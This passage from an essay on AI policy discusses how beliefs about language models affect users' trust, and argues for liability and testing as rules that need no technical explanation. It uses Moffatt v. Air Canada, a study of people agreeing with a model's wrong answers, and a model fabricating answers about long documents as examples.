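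That does not necessarily protect them from false answers, since an invented court case can be perfectly consistent. Participants agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer, but the figures show how little basis participants had for judging the answers. The researchers did not test whether the machine video changed how people responded specifically to wrong answers.

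The machine video also described real features of how language models produce text, so its effect is not evidence that a *false* description would make people careful. And the participants watched one video, then did a short task with nothing at stake. The experiment does suggest that changing people's beliefs about AI is easier than changing how they use it. A slogan that spreads a false belief to make people careful might therefore spread the belief without making them more careful.

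### Rules that need no explanation

Policymakers could try to avoid the problem by not relying on explanations. A regulator can test how a system behaves, and a court can make its owner pay for the harm it causes, without knowing why the system failed. They then don't have to revise their rules when someone corrects the explanation.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how well this can work. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after his trip, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

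Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

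Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any. The airline would have been liable whether a language model had made up the policy, a programmer had written a faulty script, or someone had forgotten to update an old answer. Correcting almost any mistaken belief about the technology would therefore leave the conclusion unchanged. Liability also gave the airline a reason to find the cause, which it was in a far better position to do than Moffatt.

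Liability still depends on somebody noticing the harm. Moffatt found out because the airline refused to pay, but a patient whose hospital risk score is too low may never learn that an accurate score would have brought extra help. Compensation is also a poor remedy for harm that money can't undo. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Reasonable care was easy to judge in that case, since the right answer was on the company's own website. It is harder to judge when nobody is sure which safeguard works. A company that blames randomness for errors might set the temperature to zero and sincerely believe it has taken care.

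Testing has a different limit, which is that a reliable result may not hold for cases that weren't tested. The navy's lemon juice kept a large fleet almost free of scurvy for years, which is about as good a practical test as anyone could ask for, but the result applied only to lemons. Results for AI systems can be just as narrow. For example, a regulator who had tested GLM 4.6 only on the shorter documents in Roig's study would have missed how often it fabricated answers about the longer ones.

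Regulators could help a great deal by requiring new tests whenever an AI system changes, just as the navy should have tested the limes. Such tests don't require a complete theory. But a commercial AI product changes constantly. Its supplier may update the model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a new tool, while customers give it longer documents and attackers try new tricks. Nobody can repeat every test after every change, so someone has to judge which changes are likely to matter, and that judgement depends on what they think causes the failures. The navy's officials thought they were still buying the same remedy, at least as sour as before, so they had no particular reason to test it.
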